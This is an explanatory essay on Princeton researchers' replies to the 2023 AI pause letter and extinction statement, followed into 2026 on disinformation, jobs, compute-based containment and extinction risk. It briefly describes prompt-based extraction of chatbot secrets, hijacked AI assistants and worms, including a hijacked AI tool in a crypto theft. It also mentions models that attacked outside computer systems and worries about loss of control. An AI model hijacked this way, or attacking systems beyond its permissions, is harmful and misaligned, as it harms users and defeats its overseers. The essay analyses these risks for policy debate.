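# Princeton researchers' replies to the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

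## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the authors of the two replies

In the spring of 2023 two public statements warned that artificial intelligence could bring catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, published an open letter (the pause letter) asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single sentence (the extinction statement) calling the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied to the pause letter in an essay (the March essay). Narayanan then replied to the extinction statement in a second essay (the May essay), written with two people from outside Princeton, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researcher and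 teacher Jeremy Howard.

Much of the disagreement is about which dangers deserve attention first. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity's prospects would never recover, though in this debate people mostly mean extinction. One possible cause is rogue AI, an AI system that acts on its own against human interests and that people can no longer control. Another is a person doing enormous damage with an AI system that obeys every instruction.

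Present harms are those caused by AI systems already in use, such as people relying on a chatbot's mistakes, companies training image generators on artists' work without paying for it, and badly secured systems leaking private data. During the argument over the pause letter, Narayanan granted that the long-term concerns were valid but complained, in a tweet that Techdirt quoted, that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them "to divert attention from present harms".

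### The pause letter

In mid-March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to produce more text. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, about a week later, but reached the general public only the following week.

The institute wanted all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and include every major developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue. The institute explained in a follow-up, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that people could also keep using products already on the market.

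"More powerful than GPT-4" is a loose threshold. In the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that it was unclear what would count. The Future of Life Institute answered that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover every run above some limit, but it did not specify the limit. In practice, the request applied to what the institute called "a very small pool of actors", the few companies with enough computing power to surpass GPT-4.

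Six months was supposed to buy time for something else. The labs and outside experts would use it to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would then enforce, and a system that followed them should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Alongside this the Future of Life Institute listed what it wanted from policymakers:

- new regulatory authorities for AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
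- watermarks and other means of telling real material from synthetic, and of tracing leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical research on AI safety
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

The institute conceded in its FAQ that nobody could build all that in six months. It hoped a pause would direct political will toward the longer list. As precedents, it cited technologies that societies had already held back, such as human cloning, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA experiments after a voluntary halt.

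Most people remember the pause letter for four questions near the top. The first was "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" The second was about automating away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". The third asked about building nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the last was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The letter therefore combined quite different kinds of worries. Propaganda and lost jobs were familiar political subjects in 2023, while the last two questions are about existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor arranged their reply around these questions.

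Staff at the institute wrote the text. They consulted, among others, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both signed. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the first signatories in Fortune on 29 March. Two days later the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, and the total on its site has since reached 31,810. Other signatories included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had spent years criticizing large language models as unreliable. The institute acknowledged that not all of its signatories agreed with it entirely.

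Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added false names to the list of signatories. PC Gamer's article *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* cited a Vice report that these included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The article also named the Musk Foundation as the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, at about €3.5 million. Several critics pointed to this donation because Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left it on bad terms.

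### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The preamble was more than twice as long, as DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In it the center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, suggested using a single sentence, which he thought would draw a broader consensus than a long letter.

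Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed the extinction statement, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on the day the statement was released, counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted the signatures of professors from Chinese universities and of specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and mentioned that no leader from Meta had signed.

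Some of these people had not signed the pause letter. Bill Gates had declined, doubting that a pause by one group would solve anything, and Altman had complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Both signed the extinction statement in May. One likely reason is that the statement called for no specific action, whereas the pause proposed in the letter would have stopped OpenAI's next large training run.

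The extinction statement is brief and therefore vague. "Extinction from AI" could mean rogue AI, a terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot's help, or a war that automated weapons set off. The statement includes no date or estimate of likelihood, so someone who expected disaster within five years and someone who thought it barely possible this century could both sign it. It also includes no remedy, so a signatory might want a ban, a licensing system, or only more money for research. It lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking the three.

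Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave a little of this detail in the press release. He said the threat came from future AI systems and called for an effort on the scale of international cooperation over nuclear war. He also wrote that governments should deal with "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" at the same time. But the signatories had signed only the sentence, not the press release, so anyone who wanted to argue with them had to guess what they believed. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan did so, and parts of the May essay depend on their guesses being right.

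### The authors and their institutions

Narayanan is a computer scientist who has researched online privacy, how companies track people on the web, and cultural bias in machine learning. He is based at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), a joint initiative of the university's engineering school and its school of public and international affairs. The center, founded in 2005, brings together technologists, social scientists and policy scholars to study how digital technology affects society. CITP (2025) lists its research areas as platforms and digital infrastructure; data science, AI and society; and privacy and security.

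Arvind Narayanan now directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. His term began in July 2023, after both essays had come out, and he was on sabbatical for the academic year before, according to Rouse (2023), *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan to lead Center for Information Technology Policy*. Sayash Kapoor was a doctoral student at the center when the essays came out. According to his home page, *Sayash Kapoor*, he is still a doctoral candidate there and will join the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant professor in the fall of 2027.

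Neither Lazar nor Howard had a post at Princeton. Lazar was a professor of philosophy at the Australian National University and has since moved to Johns Hopkins University, where his research group works on the ethics and governance of AI. Howard was a co-founder of fast.ai, which offers free courses in deep learning (the technique behind modern AI), and an honorary professor at the University of Queensland. He has since founded a research company, Answer.AI. The conference organizer Web Directions introduces him as Answer.AI's chief executive on its page *Jeremy Howard*.

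The May essay is only partly a Princeton document, because only one of its three authors worked there. It appeared on fast.ai's site with a note presenting it as a collaboration across disciplines. The March essay is more clearly a Princeton document, since both of its authors belonged to the center. But neither essay mentions the center, and it would be a mistake to read either as the center's official position.

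The March and May essays both appeared in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter that Narayanan and Kapoor had been writing as a companion to a book of the same name, which came out in September 2024. The May essay also appeared on fast.ai. "Snake oil" is an American expression for a worthless remedy, and Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticized AI products that don't do what their sellers promise.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, after an essay they had published that April. In it they argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and should not expect a sudden leap to superintelligence. They said they changed the name because their focus was shifting from AI's present-day effects to its medium-term future. In *At a glance*, an index of their work, they describe the older project as one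 of "calling out dubious and harmful AI applications deployed here and now". Their reply to the pause letter belongs to that earlier period.

### The reactions of spring 2023, in order

Narayanan and Kapoor published *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* in AI Snake Oil on 29 March, the day the pause letter made the news. They argued that the institute had focused on speculative dangers instead of harms AI was already causing, and that a halt to training was a poor way to deal with either.

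Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the letter from the opposite side on the same day. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) called a six-month pause better than nothing and said he respected those who had signed. He had refused to sign because he thought the letter was "asking for too little to solve" the problem, and he wanted a halt with no end date.

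Two days later, on 31 March, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell responded with a statement. Their 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", is the first reference in the pause letter. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but wrote that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", a passage Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In its summary of the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traced the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor.

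Narayanan and Kapoor were close to this camp. They had recommended the 2021 paper and a Twitter thread by Bender about the letter to their readers. The Future of Life Institute published its FAQ on 31 March too, insisting that it cared about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power as well as more powerful future systems.

The extinction statement and the reply to it appeared within hours of each other on 30 May. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that other risks from AI are as important as extinction and much more urgent, and that the people who control the technology are a greater danger than the technology itself. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the extinction statement and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully.

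Another group of researchers, including Gebru, published its own statement on AI harms. VentureBeat reported in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, shared it along with the view of a policy group she belonged to that present harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention. So at least some people who worried about present harms saw no need to play down future ones.

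No pause followed. The leading companies went on to train larger models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

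## The March 2023 reply: present harms and the case against a pause

In their March essay for AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the Future of Life Institute that misinformation, safety and the effect on jobs were three of the main risks of AI. But they thought the institute's letter focused on the wrong version of each, and for every speculative harm in the letter they named one that was already hurting people.

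### Disinformation and everyday errors

The letter's first question was about machines flooding information channels with propaganda. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Marcus had warned in *AI's Jurassic Park moment* that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation".

Narayanan and Kapoor thought this misjudged what holds propagandists back. Lies were already easy to produce, and the hard part is getting them in front of people who might believe them. They had made this argument a few weeks earlier in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, after someone leaked Meta's language model LLaMA, and they credited Lazar with suggesting it. They pointed out that slightly weaker models had been public for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They admitted they could be wrong, and said people should rethink the risk if no reports of malicious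 use appeared over the next few months. They made an exception for chatbots that hold a personalized conversation, which can persuade someone far better than a mass message can. They considered this probably the biggest threat from language models in both disinformation and fraud.

They worried more about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. A language model generates plausible sentences whether or not they are true, so someone who trusts it on a medical or financial question can be harmed without anyone intending it. Their example was the technology news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. They also mentioned a viral story about a dog that survived because ChatGPT suggested the right diagnosis, and wrote that nobody would hear about the wrong ones.

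The errors are now well documented, especially on elections. McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), describes a study of seven chatbots before the US midterms. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline, causing them to miss it, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Claude was wrong one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, though Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

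Other tests had similar results. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put voters' questions to six models and judged that 12% of the English answers could seriously mislead. They chose ten states because their election rules were changing or disputed, so the national rate of misleading answers is probably lower. The share of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

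Chatbots do seem to have improved. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that testers in 2024 rated about half of the answers inaccurate, although the questions and models were different. But more people now depend on the answers. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) cited a survey in which two in five Americans said they had looked up election information with AI. None of these tests followed actual voters, so they are evidence of chatbot errors but not of automation bias.

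The record on deliberate disinformation is more mixed. Malicious use has since appeared. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) noted that bad actors had already used AI to fake images, videos and voices of public figures. There is also good evidence for the exception Narayanan and Kapoor made. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, with nearly 77,000 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompting up to 27%. Personalization mattered less than either, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor had expected. The methods that made a model more persuasive also made its claims less accurate.

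The people in those experiments, however, were already talking to the model. A propagandist would still have to bring people into the conversation, so distribution remains a problem. The propagandist could get around it by getting false material into the chatbots people already use. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots' mistakes in voter guides often came from websites that AI seemed to have helped write. The errors on those sites may only have been careless, but a propagandist could plant false material the same way. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* had treated AI's effect on distribution as an open question.

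So far, the popular chatbots resist propaganda fairly well. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. When De la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about election fraud, no model endorsed the false claim in more than 4% of its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that careless errors deserved more attention than they were getting, but their case for worrying less about propaganda holds only as long as distributing it stays difficult.

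### Jobs, exam scores and power over workers

The letter's second question was whether to automate away all jobs. To show that this was a current issue, the institute cited OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 for the claim that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Narayanan and Kapoor called this criti-hype, meaning criticism that repeats exaggerated claims by a technology's makers about its power. They thought it helped the companies, because readers who are frightened by the technology also come to believe that the companies have built something extraordinary.

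Much of the excitement about GPT-4 came from its exam results, including a reported score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an earlier post in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, gave two reasons for ignoring such scores. The first was contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the questions, or close copies of them, in its training data. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. On easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, it regularly solved those from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it could produce a link to the contest, which it must have memorized. This objection is weaker for the bar exam because OpenAI had apparently used newly written questions there, as the post acknowledged in a footnote.

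The second reason applies even when the exam questions are new. A test for humans is valid because a person who passes it usually has other skills that the job needs. A language model has been trained on so many similar questions that it can pass with much shallower reasoning. Answering bar exam questions is also not what lawyers do at work. The post recommended studying professionals who use AI in their actual work. It called the replacement of professionals far-fetched and pointed out that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 jobs in the 1950 US census, elevator operator.

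Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take power away from workers and concentrate it in a few companies. Firms had built image generators from artists' work without crediting or paying them, and people who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour. A pause on new training would not help either group. They suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, but admitted that the political will was missing.

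In 2026 the objection to exam scores still looks sound as a point about method, but AI systems have since done well at real work, the kind of evidence the post asked for. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Those figures rest on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but outside evaluators see a similar trend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models were quickly gaining skills useful for AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to track. Calling AI systems "human-competitive at general tasks" was an exaggeration in March 2023 but is much less of one now, and the charge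 of criti-hype is fair only where claims are exaggerated.

The wider economy has changed less. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026, and in November the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Neither is a count of lost jobs, but replacing workers on a large scale should raise productivity sharply, so the end of all jobs remains speculative. It is also less separate from the harm Narayanan and Kapoor emphasized than their pairing suggests, because a company that can replace its staff with software has more power over the staff who remain.

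### Loss of control and security holes

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the least space to the letter's last two questions, about nonhuman minds replacing people and about losing control of civilization. They recognized a need to think about AI's long-term impact, but wrote that "sci-fi worries have sucked up the oxygen" and drawn resources away from pressing risks. They gave no figures to show this.

They chose security as the pressing risk. Users had already extracted confidential details from almost every chatbot on the market by wording their requests cleverly. This would become more dangerous once companies connected language models to email, files and other software. An attacker who took over a personal assistant could make it reveal private data or shut down systems, and a worm might spread across the internet from one model to another. None of this required a more capable model than those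 already in use. They wanted companies to work with academic researchers on the problem, and feared that talk of existential risk would make companies lock their models down instead.

In late October 2026, for example, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company's investigation found that they had hijacked an AI tool during the attack. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, one of Binance's own, was the only novelty and that the other steps, including sham job interviews, needed no AI. The theft still closely fits the March essay, because a company had connected an AI tool to something valuable and attackers turned the tool against the company, with no rogue AI involved.

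Loss of control has not happened, but it has become harder to dismiss as science fiction. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", because nobody is certain how to make AI systems behave as intended. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, and Anthropic's figures on its own research suggest that this has partly begun. A skeptic could call Kaplan's warning criti-hype from a company that sells AI. The fear that companies would lock down their models has so far come true only in part. Companies have blocked some uses, but Anthropic also planned to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

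### The case against containment

Narayanan and Kapoor traced the proposal for a pause to a "containment mindset", borrowed from nuclear weapons and human cloning. Containment means limiting a technology's risks by restricting who can build or hold it. They gave four reasons why it would probably fail with language models:

- Models cost orders of magnitude less to build than nuclear weapons, and the cost was falling fast.
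- The knowledge of how to build them was already widespread.
- Making models larger was no longer the main source of progress. New abilities and new risks would come mostly from connecting models to other software, in thousands of applications.
- Developers were compressing models to run on ordinary devices. A four-gigabyte version of LLaMA, in the same class as GPT-3, ran on a 2020 MacBook Air.

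The laptop example is the most vivid of these, and nobody could now withdraw a model that people have copied onto their own machines. But the institute had asked only for a halt to new training at the few companies able to surpass GPT-4. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so a laptop that could run a similar model in 2023 showed that an advanced capability might stay scarce for about three years. Whether a restriction is worthwhile then depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with the time.

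Recent events in China suggest that some delay is possible. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. Its rival Z.AI was already behind schedule on its next flagship model, and the rule could delay the release into 2027.

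At least part of the delay that had already happened came instead from American companies getting better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on a review of more than 300 documents, described how Chinese developers had relied on distillation to make up for their shortage of chips. Restricting chips and preventing distillation are both forms of containment, and both appear to hurt these developers. This also weakens the argument from widespread know-how, because Z.AI and Moonshot know how to build a language model but still need chips or a stronger model to learn from.

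However, while its flagship was late, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and said a new design let the model match others about three times its size. The chip rule's effect is also still mostly a forecast.

Better ways of training and designing models are the main obstacle to containing AI by limiting computing power. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that this algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Regulators have used that number as a threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a rule based on it alone could miss some highly capable models, and said the company now recommended a threshold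 ten times lower, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

How quickly a limit of this kind goes out of date depends on how quickly the computation needed to reach a given capability falls. An earlier estimate was that it fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 at between 16-fold and 60-fold. Suppose a government wants to keep a capability from developers with less than a thousandth of a leading lab's computing power. At the threefold rate, it has a little over six years before one of them catches up, compared with two and a half years at 16-fold and about 20 months at 60-fold.

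These figures may exaggerate how well a small developer can do. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, so a developer with few chips gains less from them. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's disclosure also covers only "most" Claude models. When backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, another user replied that the company's strongest models may well have used more.

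Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right early on that size was losing its importance, but only half right about what would replace it. They expected progress to come from applications and plugins. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from about April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. The leading labs do this work during training, rather than application developers, and a halt to training more powerful systems could have covered it.

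If limiting computing power works poorly, labs could try to limit capability directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that labs agree on common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning, which labs use to train models to write code and solve science problems. By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling for labs to coordinate the pace of development, a position much closer to the pause letter than any the leading companies had supported in 2023.

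### Product safety as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended product safety and consumer protection instead of containment. Regulators would focus on a company's products and their effects on users rather than on the underlying model. The same language model might be used in a search engine, a personal assistant and a medical tool, and each needs its own rules because each can cause different harms. The essay did not elaborate, but Narayanan and Kapoor later developed a broader case for resilience, which means strengthening the people and institutions that AI could harm.

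Wrong answers about voting are a good test case because the harm is specific and the seller can act to reduce it. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now draws on registration deadlines and polling places that Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. But Schaul and Duncan found that such partnerships at OpenAI and Anthropic had not prevented significant errors. A company held accountable for those errors would have more reason to fix them, while a pause would have put no pressure on it. Security rules for AI tools that can access money or private data make sense for the same reason.

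Product safety rules offer less protection to the workers described in the March essay. An artist whose pictures trained an image generator isn't its customer, and neither is someone paid $2 an hour to filter its output. Those harms are matters for copyright, labor and tax law, as the essay's proposal for a tax suggests.

It also does little about dangers that arise before there is a product. When a lab uses an unreleased model to help build the next one, there is no consumer to protect. Besides the pause, the institute asked for oversight of highly capable systems and outside audits, which could apply at that stage, and for liability for harm, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor wanted. They responded to the six-month pause at length but barely addressed the institute's other requests.

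## The May 2023 reply: is extinction an urgent priority?

In the March essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had mostly steered the discussion from speculative dangers to present ones. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan dealt with extinction directly in the May essay. They granted that recent progress might have made it more likely that a rogue AI would one day wipe out humanity, but they denied that preventing this was a global priority. Their main argument runs like this:

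1. A global priority has to be urgent as well as important.
2. Most people who signed the extinction statement think runaway AI is some way off and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee.
3. The risk of extinction from AI is therefore not urgent.
4. Other risks from AI are as important and much more urgent, because the harm has already begun and people can reduce it now.
5. Those other risks should therefore come first.

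The most direct response appeared soon afterwards on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. The host of the podcast The AGI Show wrote it while on sabbatical to study existential risk.

### Importance and urgency

In *Yes, avoiding extinction from AI is an urgent priority*, the podcast host objected to calling the other risks equally important, because extinction is permanent, whereas a society can recover from inequality or concentrated power. Recovery is usually possible from inequality, but less clearly so from concentrated power. Lazar and his co-authors feared that governments and companies would use AI to undermine freedom, and a dictatorship that used AI to prevent its overthrow might never end. For that reason, some philosophers also count a permanent dystopia as an existential risk. How much a danger matters also depends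 on its likelihood, which neither side estimated.

The step from "some way off" to "not urgent" is weaker because it assumes that a distant danger can wait. The podcast host replied that a hard enough problem is urgent long before it arrives. If people need 20 years to learn how to control superhuman AI, and such AI is 20 years away, they have to start now. Lazar and colleagues partly answered this by arguing that nobody should trust a society to handle future AI if it won't do the hard work of handling today's. Practice with audits and security rules would probably carry over, but it would help less with a problem that appears only once AI systems are more capable than the people overseeing them.

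The extinction statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a" global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so someone could sign it and still want to spend more on present harms. Lazar and colleagues took a global priority to be one of the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. They asked whether AI was as pressing as the ongoing pandemic, the war in Ukraine that had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat, or climate change. The question is fair, since "alongside" suggests comparable weight, but it is a reason to rank AI lower on the list rather than leave it off.

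### Is the danger still far off?

The claim about what most signatories believed was a guess, though a reasonable one in 2023. The podcast host cited three forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can). Hassabis expected it within a decade, Hinton within 20 years, and Altman in the first half of the century. Ten or twenty years is some way off, but people who give rough dates are not obviously waiting for an advance that nobody can foresee.

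By 2026 prominent people in the field sounded much more alarmed. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

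Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) also quoted Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. He now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A year earlier, in *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that they could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

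Machine learning researchers have given similar estimates before. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cited, the typical researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and at 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate stands out because it covers a ten-year period and because his job is to prevent the outcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers have little value. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they pointed out that an insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. There is no record of similar events and no precise model for extinction by AI, so an estimate is only a personal judgment. They called the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that its true probability might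 be zero and that research could help to find out whether it is. They compared it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until further measurements settled whether it would.

This is a good reason not to base policy on a figure of 10%, but it also counts against the May essay. If nobody can say how likely dangerous AI is, or when it might come, nobody can be confident that it depends on an unforeseeable advance. The essay also relied on a premise about what signatories believed, and Hinton, one of the best known of them, now calls a 10% risk of extinction reasonable. The views of a few prominent people don't show what everyone who signed believes, but the case for treating the danger as remote is much weaker than it was in 2023.

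### The challenge to shut down

Lazar and colleagues also posed a dilemma for the signatories. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, company leaders who signed should close their data centers at once and put governments in charge, and researchers who signed should demand an end to such systems instead of working to make them safe. If the signatories did not believe this, the danger was not urgent.

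The podcast host answered that no company can solve the problem by stopping alone, because a less careful competitor would take the lead. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. The way out would be an international agreement, and the host suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, gave a similar explanation in 2026, writing that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals.

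That explains how a company leader can be sincerely afraid and still carry on, but not why the leader would not ask governments to stop everyone at once. Bengio and Russell had come close to asking for this by signing the pause letter, which Altman had not signed.

Another position, between the two sides of the dilemma, is that today's systems are fairly safe but those of a few years from now may not be. Hubinger (writing as evhub) holds roughly this view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" and explained why he was still very worried about future ones. It makes sense for someone with this view to keep studying current systems while calling the danger urgent.

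The companies have since moved toward collective restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading labs called for tools to slow automated AI development. In September, Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for labs to slow down, according to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026).

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which could loosen as safety techniques improve. To measure this, they suggested using Pachocki's measure of how well a model predicts text, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control (quoted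 in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

None of this amounts to shutting down. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had attacked outside computer systems, but OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Lazar and colleagues had pointed to a mismatch between how company leaders described the danger and how they behaved. Since then, the leaders' warnings have grown more specific, but their companies are still building AI systems.

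### Rogue humans

The May essay argued that any harm a rogue AI might do was far more likely to come first from a "rogue human" using AI. The extinction statement does not exclude this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains that misuse is one of the two main routes to extinction that scholars discuss. It cites an experiment in which researchers used an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. A signatory could therefore accept the point about rogue humans entirely. The remaining dispute is whether guarding against human failings would be enough.

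Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the view that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. They call the reasoning behind it the Argument from Human Frailty, where frailty means the ordinary limits of people and organizations, including ignorance, carelessness and malice. The argument is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human frailty, so reducing the relevant frailties reduces the threat. Society also has other good reasons to reduce them.

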